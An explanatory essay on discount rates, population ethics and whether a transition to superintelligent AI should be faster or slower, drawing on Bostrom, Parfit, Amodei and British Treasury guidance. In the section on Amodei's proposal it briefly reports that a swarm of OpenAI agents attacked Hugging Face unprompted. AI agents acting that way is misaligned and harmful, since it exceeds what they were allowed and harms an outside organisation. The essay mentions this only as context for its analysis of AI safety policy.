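# Time discounting and the pace of a great transition: weighing present lifespans against a vast future

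## The choice between a faster and a gentler transition

Time discounting is the practice of counting a benefit for less the later it arrives. Economists use it to compare the cost of building a dam now with the value of the electricity it will yield over the next fifty years, and health planners use it to weigh the price of a vaccine against the illnesses it will prevent decades from now. It also bears on how fast a society should go through a great transition, a change to much greater technological power that may end in catastrophe or in far longer and better lives. Twenty years ago, writers on the subject had space settlement and molecular machinery in mind. Most recent work concerns superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

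In its simplest form, the choice is whether a society of 8 billion people should make the transition today, with a 10% chance that it kills everyone, or spend ten years preparing first, which lowers the chance to 5%. If the transition succeeds, medicine becomes so good that ageing and disease kill very few people, and humanity has a fair chance of lasting for an extremely long time.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) likens the decision to that of a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery may kill the patient, but going without it carries a small daily risk that accumulates. A more skilful surgeon may be available next year, though the patient may die before then. Bostrom offers this analogy in place of Russian roulette, a comparison other writers favour, in which a player who declines to pull the trigger is unharmed. Waiting does not avoid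 harm in this case, since about 170,000 people die every day as things are.

The surgical comparison is weaker on consent. A patient decides about their own body, but a transition would affect 8 billion people at once, and Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick have reason to want it sooner than the young do.

### What a delay changes

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, so some 620 million would die during a ten-year delay. That is an upper limit on the deaths the delay would cause, because even a very successful transition would not stop people dying immediately, since new treatments have to be tested and manufactured.

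A ten-year delay also postpones the long future. If a successful civilisation would support vastly more people than the Earth does now, ten years' worth of those lives never happen. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, called this the opportunity cost of delayed technological development. By his estimates, it is enormous in absolute terms but small relative to a future that could last billions of years.

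The reason for waiting is to raise the chance that the long future begins at all. In the simple case, ten years of preparation halve the transition risk, the one-off chance that the transition itself ends in catastrophe, from 10% to 5%. But during those ten years the society is also exposed to other threats that could end it, such as a nuclear war or an engineered plague. If this background risk is half a percent a year, the chance of surviving both the decade and the transition is about 90.4%, compared with 90% for going today, so the background risk cancels nearly all the gain from waiting. Anyone who argues for delay on safety grounds therefore needs a view about the background risk as well as the transition risk.

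Finally, the pace of the transition affects the people who live through it. Bostrom thinks the period just before superintelligence could be dangerous, with weaker AI systems spreading the means to make biological weapons or helping to set off a major war. If the death rate does shift sharply around that time, he expects it to rise, which is a reason to get through the period quickly. But a slow transition gives workers time to find new jobs and legislatures time to adapt, and a fast one may not. "Gentler" covers both a lower chance of disaster and less disruption to people's lives, and a policy could deliver one without the other.

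### Three reasons for discounting

The choice weighs effects that come soon against effects that come later, so it needs a discount rate, which is the yearly percentage by which a later benefit counts for less than an equal benefit now. People use discount rates for three separate reasons, which are easy to confuse.

People in the future may be richer. A hundred dollars does more good for a poor person than for a rich one, so if incomes rise, the same sum will do less good in fifty years than it would today.

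The benefit may never arrive, because the pension fund could fail, the person could die before collecting, or there could be no people left. If a benefit due in fifty years has a 1% chance each year of falling through, the chance that it arrives is about 61%.

Someone may also care less about a later pleasure or pain simply because it is later, even when it is certain to arrive and the person who has it will be no richer. Economists call this pure time preference and write it as ρ (the Greek letter rho). People have long disagreed about whether it is defensible when other people's lives are at stake.

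A pure time preference of 1% a year also reduces a benefit fifty years away to about 61% of its undiscounted value, as the 1% hazard did. But a hazard rate is an estimate that evidence can correct and precautions can lower, whereas no measurement can settle ρ, the rate of pure time preference. The distinction also matters in practice because a person choosing when to make a dangerous transition already counts the chances of death and extinction directly. If those chances also go into the discount rate, the same deaths are counted twice. Bostrom therefore uses his discount rate for pure time preference alone.

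The economist Frank Ramsey worked out in 1928 how growth and pure time preference combine. The modern version of his result is

discount rate = ρ + η × g

where ρ is pure time preference, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η (eta) is the percentage by which an extra dollar loses its worth to someone who becomes 1% richer. Take ρ = 1%, η = 1.5 and g = 2%. Next year people will be 2% richer, so an extra dollar will do them 3% less good. Add 1% because next year is later, and the rate is 4%. With continuous compounding, $100 of goods in fifty years then counts for about $13.50 today. Some economists put a small chance of extinction into ρ as well, which does no harm as long as nobody counts that chance again somewhere else.

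The growth term applies to goods and money because they are only a means to welfare, and each extra dollar adds less welfare as people get richer. A year of healthy life does not become less valuable to the person living it when the people around her get richer. If anything, people value it more as they grow richer themselves. Bostrom cites work by the economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones, who argued that richer societies spend a growing share of income on health because extra consumption loses its value faster than extra years of life do.

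Converting years of life into money first gives the same answer. If a year of life is worth $100,000 of goods today and the welfare in it stays the same, people in fifty years will pay more dollars for that year because they will be richer. With the numbers above, its dollar value grows by 3% a year and reaches about $448,000. Discounted at the full 4%, that is about $61,000 today, the same as $100,000 discounted at 1%. The growth term cancels out, leaving only ρ. It is therefore a mistake to hold the dollar value of a year of life fixed and then discount it at the full rate for money.

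That mistake would be unusually bad here, because the transition is expected to make people rich very quickly. If growth rose to 20% a year, the formula would give a discount rate of 31% for money. If that rate were applied to lives, a person who escapes death ten years into the boom would count for less than a twentieth as much as a person who escapes it today, only because the economy had grown.

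### How two moral views order the same two options

Discounting determines how much the timing of a benefit matters, but not whose benefits count. The literature relies mainly on two answers to that question. On the existing-people view, only the interests of people now alive count. On the total view, an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains, no matter who has it or when they live.

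In the earlier example of 8 billion people, ignoring background risk, acting today gives a 90% chance that everyone survives the transition and a 10% chance that nobody does, so the expected number of survivors is 7.2 billion. If the society waits, about 620 million people die before the transition, and the remaining 7.38 billion have a 95% chance of surviving it, which gives 7.0 billion expected survivors. On the existing-people view, acting today is therefore better by nearly 200 million expected survivors, even though it is twice as likely to kill everyone.

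This is a crude head count that holds the world's death rate fixed and leaves out the ten years people live while they wait. Those years would matter a good deal if the transition added only a decade or two to people's lives, but they hardly matter if a very long life follows. Bostrom assumes a life expectancy of about 1,400 years after success, compared with an average of 40 years remaining now.

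The total view reverses the order and favors waiting, which raises the chance of a long future from 90% to 95% but shortens that future by ten years. If the future would last even a million years, ten years is one part in a hundred thousand, far less than the gain in probability. Bostrom argued in 2003 that when speed and safety conflict, someone who wants the greatest total welfare should choose safety every time, while someone concerned with existing people has to weigh their risk of dying of old age against their risk of dying in a catastrophe.

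Neither view comes with a fixed preference for speed or caution, though. If ten years of preparation could cut the risk from 10% to 2%, the existing-people view would favour waiting too. And the total view favours waiting only if ρ is very low. At a pure time preference of 1%, delaying the whole future by ten years cuts its value by almost a tenth, which is more than the extra five points of probability are worth, so the total view would favour going ahead now. The break-even ρ in this example is roughly half a percent a year, so a seemingly minor choice of discount rate can affect the conclusion as much as the choice between moral theories.

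### A proposal for "an extra year or two"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay, that AI companies should slow the rate at which they improve their models (Amodei, 2026). His two reasons are that AI has begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face that summer without anyone asking them to. He writes that if slowing down gave developers "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used the time to advance alignment (the work of making AI systems behave as people intend), that could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

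He also feels the case for a faster transition. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

The claim about a year or two depends on the slowdown gaining that time and on people using it. Amodei thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 failed because people could not have used the time well, as models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangerous ones. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, the time would go to better-run operations, including the monitoring and containment of models; alignment; interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model; and testing. Amodei adds that the public needs time to deliberate about how society uses the technology, but he does not want training to halt.

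Amodei does not give a figure for the risk with or without a delay, but the crude head count shows how much a delay would have to reduce it. At the present rate, about 124 million people, or 1.6% of those alive, die in two years. If the risk starts at 10%, a two-year delay is worthwhile on the existing-people view if it lowers the risk below about 8.6%. That is a small reduction, so someone who shares Amodei's view of what the time could do should think the delay worthwhile on either moral view, but someone who thinks the time would be wasted should not.

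In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but again argues for slowing it down and sketches legislation to do so. He also objects to treating the danger as a roll of dice with fixed odds, since the odds depend on how carefully people build. His objection applies to the simple case above, which assumes that the 5% arrives after ten years. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei called that substantial in an industry whose leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is using the time to protect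 its models from theft and improve alignment, and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) ran the measures through a model of AI progress that he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project maintain. Their median estimate is that the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues meanwhile, though they suspect the true figure is slightly higher. Amodei also proposes barring each markedly stronger model from work on its successors for its first 60 to 90 days, which they estimate would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has so far promised a trial period of 14 days. These estimates come from one group's model and have wide ranges, but they show that the delay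 to a training run can differ from the delay to the transition, which is the only one that belongs in the comparison.

Lifland's larger disagreement is about how much a given delay would reduce the risk. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that this would probably require an agreement between the United States and China, because the American lead is nowhere near that long.

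## Choosing a discount rate for lives

At a pure time preference of 1% a year, one life now counts for as much as about 145 lives 500 years from now. At 3%, it counts for as much as about 2.6 million. The difference is so large because the discount compounds, halving the weight of a later life about every 70 years at 1% and about every 23 years at 3%.

The choice of ρ also limits how much the whole future can be worth. An endless series of equal yearly amounts, discounted at a constant rate, adds up to one year's amount divided by the rate. If welfare stayed at its present level for ever and ρ were 1%, the discounted total would therefore be 100 times this year's welfare, and a billion years of civilisation would count for no more than one undiscounted century.

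| ρ, per year | Lives in 500 years that equal one life now | Value of an endless future at today's level of welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6 | 1,000 years' worth |
| 0.5% | 12 | 200 years' worth |
| 1% | 145 | 100 years' worth |
| 3% | 2.6 million | 33 years' worth |

The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill, in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, argue that the effects of our actions on the very distant future usually matter most, and they accept that a rate of 1% would sink the argument. At that rate, everything after the first hundred years makes up about 37% of the value of an endless future. (They put it at about a third of what the first century contains, but it is closer to 58% of that.)

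### The case for zero

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that when someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness from a universal point of view. Frank Ramsey, in the 1928 paper behind the discounting formula, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weakness of imagination. The economist Arthur Pigou thought people have a defective "telescopic faculty" that makes future pleasures look smaller than they are. Greaves and MacAskill also list Roy Harrod, Robert Solow, Nicholas Stern and John Broome among those who endorse a zero rate.

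The case against discounting future lives rests on fairness between people. A child who dies of a disease in 2300 will lose as many years as a child who dies of it today, and her parents will grieve as much. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared distance in time with distance in space. If someone leaves broken glass in a wood far from home and a child steps on it a century later, neither the distance nor the delay makes the carelessness less serious.

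Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen later reversed the example, asking readers to imagine learning at 21 that they must soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one life in Cleopatra's time, some 2,050 years ago, would have outweighed about 700 million lives today, so a very small benefit to her could have justified the death.

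Parfit came to the subject through nuclear power. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, his example of a grave harm to later generations is accidental death from escaped radiation. He had already argued in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* (1981) that economists' usual practice of discounting such effects is unjustified. In an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, he goes through the reasons people give for the practice and finds that each concerns something that only roughly correlates with time, rather than time itself.

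Predictions about the distant future are often wrong. That is a reason to discount improbable effects, but improbability does not grow by a fixed percentage a year, and some dangers become more likely over time. A container of nuclear waste may be more likely to leak in its thousandth year than in its first. Money can earn interest, so an early payment is worth more than the same payment made later, but a life cannot be invested to produce two lives later. Parfit thinks people should count the probability, the interest and the wealth of later generations separately, each at its actual size, and give time itself no weight.

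In *Counting the Cost of Global Warming*, Broome (1992) examined how far people may discount future harm from climate change. He distinguishes discounting goods from discounting well-being.

People seem to be impatient, and one might think that a democratic government should respect that. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a discussion among health economists, Matthew Taylor says that people generally prefer good experiences sooner. His colleague Hayden Holmes is less sure that this applies to health, which nobody can save or trade. He suggests asking people to choose between health profiles measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which weight each year of life by its quality. One profile might give 0.8 QALYs a year for ten years, and another 1 a year for five years followed by 0.3 a year for five. Holmes thinks many people would accept slightly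 worse health now to be healthier later.

Even clear evidence of impatience would only show how living people weigh the present against the future in their own lives. Someone who chooses a pleasure today over a larger one next year bears the loss herself, but people in 2300 have no say in what this generation does to them. The argument from impatience is more plausible when everyone affected is alive and can take part in the decision.

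### Saving and excessive sacrifice

The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that equal treatment of all generations could require an unacceptable sacrifice from the present one. Suppose giving up £1 now would yield 5p a year for ever. If nobody discounts and an extra pound is always equally useful, the yearly benefits eventually add up to more than the cost. This would be true even if the yield were a tenth of a penny and the people making the sacrifice were left with almost nothing.

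The declining value of money to richer people limits this sacrifice, and the Ramsey formula can show by how much. To get the most total welfare, a society should save until its discount rate equals r, the return on investment, so that r = ρ + η × g. If saving is the only source of growth, then g equals r multiplied by s, the share of income people save. Putting the two together gives

s = (r − ρ) / (η × r)

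If the return is 5% and η is 1.5, as before, people should save two-thirds of their income when ρ is zero, 53% when ρ is 1%, and about 27% when ρ is 3%. The last figure is roughly what the world saves now. Ramsey admitted that the saving rate he calculated was much higher than anyone would normally suggest.

Partha Dasgupta used this kind of calculation to criticise the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change. The review set ρ at 0.1% and η at 1. At a return of 4%, those values imply saving 97.5% of income, more than any society could save.

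Dasgupta accepts a zero or near-zero ρ. He thought the review had set η too low, and the formula supports this, because raising η to 3 with ρ at zero lowers the saving rate to a third. People who resist great sacrifices for richer descendants are objecting to a transfer from the poor to the rich, and η is the parameter for such transfers. The simple model also exaggerates the problem by assuming that all growth comes from saving. If new inventions would make later generations richer anyway, there is less reason to save for them.

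A person may still think that there is a limit to how much one generation must sacrifice, however large the benefit to others. Arrow thought so, and he concluded that a generation may give its own interests some extra weight. Parfit would state the limit directly. Discounting is a poor substitute because it also excuses people from tiny sacrifices. For example, a government might know that an unsealed waste store will leak and kill a million people in 500 years. If sealing it cost as much as saving one life today, that would not be an excessive sacrifice, but discounting at 3% a year would justify leaving it unsealed.

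The distinction matters for how long a society should wait before a dangerous transition. Some of the people who die during the wait would have lived much longer if the transition had gone ahead. A person can think the wait is too much to ask of them without thinking that a life in 2500 is worth less than theirs.

### Comparing endless futures

Another argument for a positive rate comes from the mathematics of infinite time. Suppose an economist lists each generation's welfare in order as an endless stream of numbers and wants to compare two such streams. It seems fair to treat them as equally good if one is only a rearrangement of the other. It also seems obvious that one stream is better if some generation is better off in it and none is worse off, which economists call the Pareto principle.

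These ideas conflict. Compare

- 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …
- 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

Both streams contain infinitely many ones and zeros, so the lower stream is a rearrangement of the upper one, and the two are equally good. But the lower stream is also better, because the second generation is better off in it and nobody is worse off.

Requiring equal treatment only when a finite number of generations change places still conflicts with the Pareto principle if the ranking has no sudden jumps (mathematicians call this continuity). Suppose only the first generation receives a benefit. Giving it to the second generation instead is just as good, since the two have swapped places, and so is giving it to the third or the thousandth. As the benefit moves later, it eventually passes any given generation, so the streams approach one in which nobody receives it. By continuity, that stream must be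 just as good as the original, which violates the Pareto principle.

Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that equal treatment, the Pareto principle and continuity conflict even under a much weaker form of continuity than this example uses. Five years earlier, Tjalling Koopmans had shown that any ranking of endless streams that meets a few technical conditions must favour earlier welfare in at least some comparisons. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed in 2003 that the usual method of giving each stream a score fails even without continuity, because no scoring system can satisfy both the Pareto principle and equal treatment, even if equal treatment is required only when finitely many generations change places.

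A positive ρ avoids the problem by giving up equal treatment. The benefit loses a little value each time it moves a year later, so its value shrinks to nothing with no jump at the end. Any positive rate does this, however small, so the theorems give no reason to prefer 1% to 0.0001%, even though those two rates imply very different values for the next thousand years.

The problem also probably does not arise for humanity's actual future. If humanity faces a 0.1% chance of extinction every year, the expected total welfare of all later years is finite, at about 1,000 times this year's, even without any pure time preference. Some economists introduce ρ to make the total finite, but the risk of extinction already does so. This answer weakens if the yearly risk could fall quickly towards zero, because humanity would then have some chance of surviving forever.

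A person who takes endless futures seriously can also accept an incomplete ranking. One method compares the running totals of two streams and prefers the one whose total eventually moves ahead and stays there. This method correctly prefers the lower stream in the example. It leaves some pairs unranked because neither running total stays ahead, but that seems a minor flaw compared with treating people's lives as less important because of when they live.

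### Concern for people near to us

Most people think that a parent may rescue her own child before a stranger's. The child matters no more than other children from a universal point of view, but her parents have reasons to help her that other people lack. Philosophers call such reasons agent-relative because they depend on who is acting. Perhaps a generation may likewise give more weight to its children and grandchildren than to people who will live centuries from now.

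Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, argues that partiality between generations can justify a positive rate, and suggests that philosophers may agree on a zero rate because they have overlooked reasons of this kind. (Delta is another symbol for pure time preference.) He thinks the argument works best for decisions that concern the whole world. A single country that favors its own people also gives less weight to foreigners alive today, which a discount rate does not capture.

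Other philosophers have questioned the consensus. Joseph Heath argued in 2017 that a zero rate, taken literally, has very radical implications, and that these are evidence against it. In a 2021 paper, Harry Lloyd defended the view that nearness in time by itself strengthens some duties, including the duty to save lives. He compared this to the special obligations many philosophers already think we have to family and friends.

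Mogensen takes up two objections from Parfit. The first is that partiality gives no reason to discount grave harms. A father may pay for his daughter's education and not a stranger's, but he may not poison the stranger's well to fund it. The second, from *Reasons and Persons*, is that partiality justifies only a limited discount. People may care more about their children than about strangers, but strangers still count for something, whereas a constant discount rate eventually reduces the weight of future people to almost nothing.

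Exponential discounting, the usual method, requires concern to fall by the same percentage every year forever. If family ties are measured by shared genes and everyone has two children, a person's total stake in each future generation stays constant, even though her tie to each descendant weakens exponentially. She shares half of her genes with a child and a quarter with a grandchild, so if a generation lasts 30 years, relatedness falls by about 2.3% a year. But the number of descendants doubles each generation. She has two children at a half each, four grandchildren at a quarter each and eight great-grandchildren at an eighth each, so every generation adds up to one.

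Shared language, culture and memories fade, but probably not by a fixed percentage each year. We are much closer to our grandchildren than to our descendants in 300 years, because we may meet our grandchildren and help to raise them. People living 300 and 600 years from now are all strangers to us, yet with ρ at 1%, the later group would count for about a twentieth as much as the earlier one.

A more realistic model would let concern fall quickly at first and then level off. Suppose a fifth of a person's concern goes to everyone regardless of date, and the remaining four-fifths fades at 3% a year. Someone 30 years away then has a weight of 0.53, someone 100 years away 0.24, and someone 500 years away 0.20. The discount rate starts at about 2.4% and falls almost to zero by three centuries. The size of the permanent part is debatable, but any permanent part rules out a constant rate.

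Special concern for the near future may therefore be defensible and still make little difference to how much the very long run counts. If the future contains a million times as much welfare as the present, it would still count 200,000 times as much when its welfare is given one-fifth the weight.

### When the right rate is uncertain

Someone who has heard all these arguments may still be unsure which rate is correct. Suppose she gives equal chances to 0.1% and 3%. Because she is unsure how much a later life counts, she should average the discount factors, the fractions by which the two rates multiply the value of that life. Using the average rate, 1.55%, would misrepresent her uncertainty.

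| Years ahead | Factor at 0.1% | Factor at 3% | Average factor | Single yearly rate with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.744 | 0.867 | 1.44% |
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.052 | 0.478 | 0.74% |
| 500 | 0.607 | 0.0000004 | 0.303 | 0.24% |

Over ten years, this method gives nearly the same result as averaging the rates. After 500 years, the 3% view contributes almost nothing, so the average factor is half of what the 0.1% view gives. Discounting at the average rate of 1.55% would make a life then count for 1/2,200 of a present life, about 660 times less than the average factor does.

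The effective rate in the last column covers the whole period from now until the given date. The rate for delaying a benefit by one more year falls faster. It is 0.25% a century from now and approaches 0.1%, the lowest candidate rate, over later centuries.

The economist Martin Weitzman gave this argument in 1998 for uncertain returns on investment, but the arithmetic also applies to uncertainty about ρ. If someone thinks zero is 10% likely to be the correct value of ρ, her average discount factor can never fall below 0.1, so a life a million years away counts for at least a tenth of a life today. At that distance, her confidence in zero affects the weight far more than whether the other candidate rate is 1% or 3%.

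Christian Gollier identified a problem with this method in Weitzman's original setting. Averaging the factors assumes that a life today has the same value under both views, while later lives have different values. If instead a life 500 years from now has the same value under both, a present life is worth 1.6 of those later lives under the 0.1% view and 2.6 million under the 3% view. The average is about 1.3 million, which corresponds to a yearly rate of nearly 2.9%, so the effective rate now moves towards the highest candidate.

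Treating a present life as the common unit seems more natural, because people who discount usually say that the future counts for less, not that the present is unusually valuable. But this is an assumption about how to compare moral views, and it can't be justified by arithmetic. The problem is less difficult when the uncertainty is about whether people will exist or how rich they will be, because evidence can settle what a given life or pound will be worth.

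A falling discount rate resembles hyperbolic discounting, in which people become more impatient as a reward gets close, and it can lead to similar changes of plan.

### What experts recommend and governments use

In a survey published in 2018, Moritz Drupp and colleagues questioned more than 200 experts on discounting, mainly economists. About 180 gave a figure for pure time preference. The most common answer was zero and the median was 0.5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 1.1%. Greaves and MacAskill write that 38% of respondents chose a rate between zero and 0.1%, and that the median among the others was 1% in an earlier report of the survey. They also say they know of no moral philosophers, and few theoretical economists, who would defend a positive rate, but the survey found more disagreement than that suggests.

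In 2023, Frikk Nesje, Drupp and colleagues published a survey that asked philosophers about discounting as well. They found that philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons. We can therefore infer little from agreement on policy about whether people agree on ρ. One person may reach a discount rate of 2% by expecting rapid growth, while another reaches it by expecting slower growth and choosing a higher ρ.

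In *Choosing the Future*, Millner and Heal (2021) distinguish two main ways to choose a discount rate for public projects, using market prices or reasoning from ethical principles about different generations. Market prices show what investors can earn and what living people will accept in return for waiting. That information is useful when a government decides whether to build a road or leave the money with taxpayers, but it is weak evidence about how much a death in 200 years matters, because people alive then do not trade in today's markets.

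The United States has mostly based its discount rates on market returns. Its 2003 guidance for federal regulations uses two rates, 3% and 7%, based on the yield on government bonds and the pre-tax return on private capital. The Biden administration replaced them with a main rate of 2% in 2023, but President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 guidance in January 2025. At 7%, £1 today is worth as much as £868 in a century. Under the 2003 guidance, officials can also test a lower rate when a rule has important effects on later generations, but they are still expected to report results at 3% and 7%.

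Britain bases its discount rate on ethical and economic assumptions. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the finance ministry's guidance from February, set the standard rate at 3.5%, made up of 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for catastrophic and systemic risk, and 2% for expected growth. For effects on life and health it used 1.5%, which leaves out the growth term. At that rate, a year of healthy life 50 years away counts for about half as much as one today. At 0.5% alone it would count for 78%, so most of the reduction comes from the allowance for risk. Anyone who used the 1.5% rate for a dangerous transition and counted the risk of catastrophe separately would have to remove that allowance to avoid counting the risk twice.

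The government has now lowered the standard rate. University of York (2026) reports that the chancellor confirmed a cut to 3% in the Budget and that ministers accepted 15 of 23 recommendations from an independent review in full, and another five in part. The economists who led the review, Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, kept pure time preference at 0.5%. They lowered expected growth from 2% to 1.5%, raised η from 1 to 1.25, and subtracted 0.5% because people have more reason to save when severe economic disasters are possible. This gives

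0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%

They rounded this up to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and the practice of other countries, then added 1 percentage point because most public projects pay off best when the economy is doing well. Most of the cut comes from lower expected growth and the allowance for disasters, so it does not mean that Britain has become more patient in the moral sense.

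Freeman and Groom keep the 0.5% rate, but cautiously. Some accounts of welfare support a rate of zero and others a positive rate, and there is little good evidence about what society prefers. They consider 0 and 0.5% the plausible choices, and choose the higher one with the help of expert opinion. Even this low rate has large effects over long periods, since it treats one life now as equal to 12 lives in 500 years.

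The February guidance handled part of that problem by asking officials to repeat their calculations without pure time preference for projects lasting more than 50 years. HM Treasury adopted this check after the Stern Review found it ethically indefensible to apply pure time preference to large, irreversible transfers of wealth from the future to the present. At the standard rates, a benefit a century away counts for 5.1% as much as the same benefit today. Without pure time preference, it counts for 7.7%. Freeman and Groom recommend ending the check because they want a single official estimate of value. They suggest that officials instead publish the undiscounted costs and benefits for each period, so that people can discuss fairness between generations separately.

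They also recommend ending the separate rate for health. Officials would value health in money, let that value rise with income, and discount it at the standard rate. If the value of health grows by 2% a year under the old guidance, the change makes no material difference, because the growth term cancels out.

British discount rates also fall over time. In the February guidance, the rate drops from 3.5% to 3% after 30 years and 2.5% after 75. Freeman and Groom recommend 3%, 2.5% and 2.25% over the same periods. Using British consumption data from 1830 to 2025, they found that ordinary ups and downs in growth hardly lower the rate, but uncertainty about whether growth will permanently settle at a much lower level does. Their schedule therefore applies the averaging argument to uncertain growth and keeps ρ fixed at 0.5%.

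Their proposals set a lower rate, starting at 1.5%, for projects that protect society from disaster. They give pandemic preparedness as an example, since its benefits arrive when people are suffering and extra resources do the most good. Safety work before a dangerous transition is somewhat similar, but the reasoning depends on a disaster leaving survivors who need help. It does not show how to value a lower chance of extinction.

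Freeman and Groom think a standard discount rate is unsuitable for projects more than 125 years long and for the largest and most complex ones. Small errors in the rate compound into enormous ones, and a transformational project may change the growth rate that officials used to calculate the discount rate. They recommend working out the effects on people's welfare directly instead. A transition to much greater technological power would have very long-lasting effects and is likely to change growth, so an official rate of 3% is no guide to how much later lives should count.

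## Whose lives the comparison counts

Even when ρ is 3%, an endless future has some value. But if only people now alive count, the welfare of everyone born later has no value, whatever ρ is.

Whose lives count also determines whether discounting favours speed or delay. Under the total view, a lower ρ favours waiting. But Bostrom found in his 2026 models that it usually favours speed under the existing-people view, because most of what a successful transition offers living people is extra years of life far in the future. Two people who agree that ρ should be zero can therefore disagree completely about the pace.

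### Why a delay changes who is born

Everyone's existence depends on when their parents conceived them. If they had conceived a month later, a different egg and sperm would have produced somebody else. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit asked how many of us could claim that we would have existed even if nobody had invented the railways.

A great transition would change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. *Person-affecting views may be dominated by possibilities of large future populations* (2019) describes how almost any action soon changes which people are born, through chaotic "butterfly effects". A delay of even a few years would do the same, and a century later hardly anyone alive would also have existed under the faster policy. One exception, which Bostrom mentions in his 2003 paper, is the fetuses and fertilised eggs existing at the time, which would become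 the same people either way.

Suppose a rushed transition leaves people in 2150 with decent but cramped lives, and ten more years of preparation would have led to much better lives for a different set of people. Nobody living in 2150 can complain that the rush made them worse off, since without it they would not exist. Yet most of us think the rush was a mistake, and that the quality of life in 2150 is part of the reason. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

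Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, traces the problem to two claims that many people find attractive:

- Existing can't be better for a person than not existing.
- One outcome can't be better than another unless it is better for some person.

Suppose a couple can create either Amy, whose life would be barely good (a welfare of 1), or Bobby, whose life would be wonderful (100). By the first claim, existing is not better for Bobby than not existing. Creating him is not better for anyone else either, so by the second claim it is no better than creating Amy. Parfit rejected this conclusion, and thought it makes no moral difference whether the same people would exist in both outcomes. But Thornley points out that a growing number of philosophers accept that it is permissible for the couple to create Amy.

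### The total view and its price

A small example makes it easier to compare the main views about whose lives count. Ten people are alive, and they can either make the transition now, with an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of catastrophe, or wait until success is certain, by which time most of them will be dead. The numbers are each person's future welfare, and a negative number means a life with more bad than good.

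| Outcome | Ten people now alive | People born later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0 each | nobody | 0 |
| Fast success | 100 each | 900 at 60, 100 at −40 | 51,000 |
| Slow success | 40 each on average | 900 others at 60, 100 others at −40 | 50,400 |
| Slow success, crowded | 40 each on average | 100,000 others at 1 | 100,400 |

On the total view, going now is worth 80% of 51,000, or 40,800. Waiting is better, at 50,400. The best argument for the view is that later lives can contain everything that makes our own worth having, such as joy, knowledge and love. The view also deals easily with the non-identity problem, because Bobby's life has more good in it than Amy's, and on this view it doesn't matter that they are different people.

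The same addition makes the crowded outcome almost twice as good as the ordinary slow success, although everyone born later has a life barely worth living. This is an example of what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion, that the total view ranks any population of people with excellent lives below some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living.

Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, describes a further demand of the total view that bears more directly on waiting. Suppose humanity could last a billion years and contain 10^17 wonderful lives, and the present generation could make this slightly more likely by accepting barely good lives instead of wonderful ones. The total view would require this sacrifice even if it raised the probability by less than one in a million.

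Some people accept the Repugnant Conclusion because they think nobody has reliable intuitions about enormous populations. In 2021 Stéphane Zuber and more than twenty other philosophers and economists published a joint statement that an adequate theory need not avoid it. People who reject the conclusion can still agree with the total view about speed, because the case for waiting only requires that a long future of good lives is worth much more than the ten years lost.

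### Counting only people now alive

On the existing-people view, going now is worth 80% of 1,000, or 800, and waiting is worth 400, so the ten people should take the risk. The philosopher Jan Narveson expressed the idea behind such views in 1973: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." A couple who decide not to have a child leave no one worse off, whereas a society that delays a cure harms the patients who die waiting for it, and those patients can object. It seems perverse to let them die to make it more likely that other people will be born.

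The trouble with counting only people who are alive now is that it makes a person's importance depend on today's date. In Parfit's example, someone leaves broken glass in a wood and a child steps on it a century later. The child is not yet alive when the glass is left, so on this view her injury counts for nothing.

The set of existing people also keeps changing. About 130 million babies are born each year, so if a society decides today to wait ten years, it will then include about 1.3 billion people its original calculation left out. Most of them will have six or seven decades left to live, so they will be more willing than old people to wait for a safer transition. The best launch date for people alive in 2026 may therefore not be the best for those alive in 2036, even if nobody has learned anything new about the risk.

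### Counting everyone who will exist

An obvious repair is necessitarianism, which counts anyone who will exist whatever we choose, no matter when they live. This seems to explain what is wrong with leaving the glass, since there will be children in a century either way. But the repair mostly fails because of the non-identity problem: hardly any *particular* people will exist either way. In the small example, the later people in a fast success are different from those in a slow one. Only the original ten exist in every outcome, so necessitarianism still favors going now.

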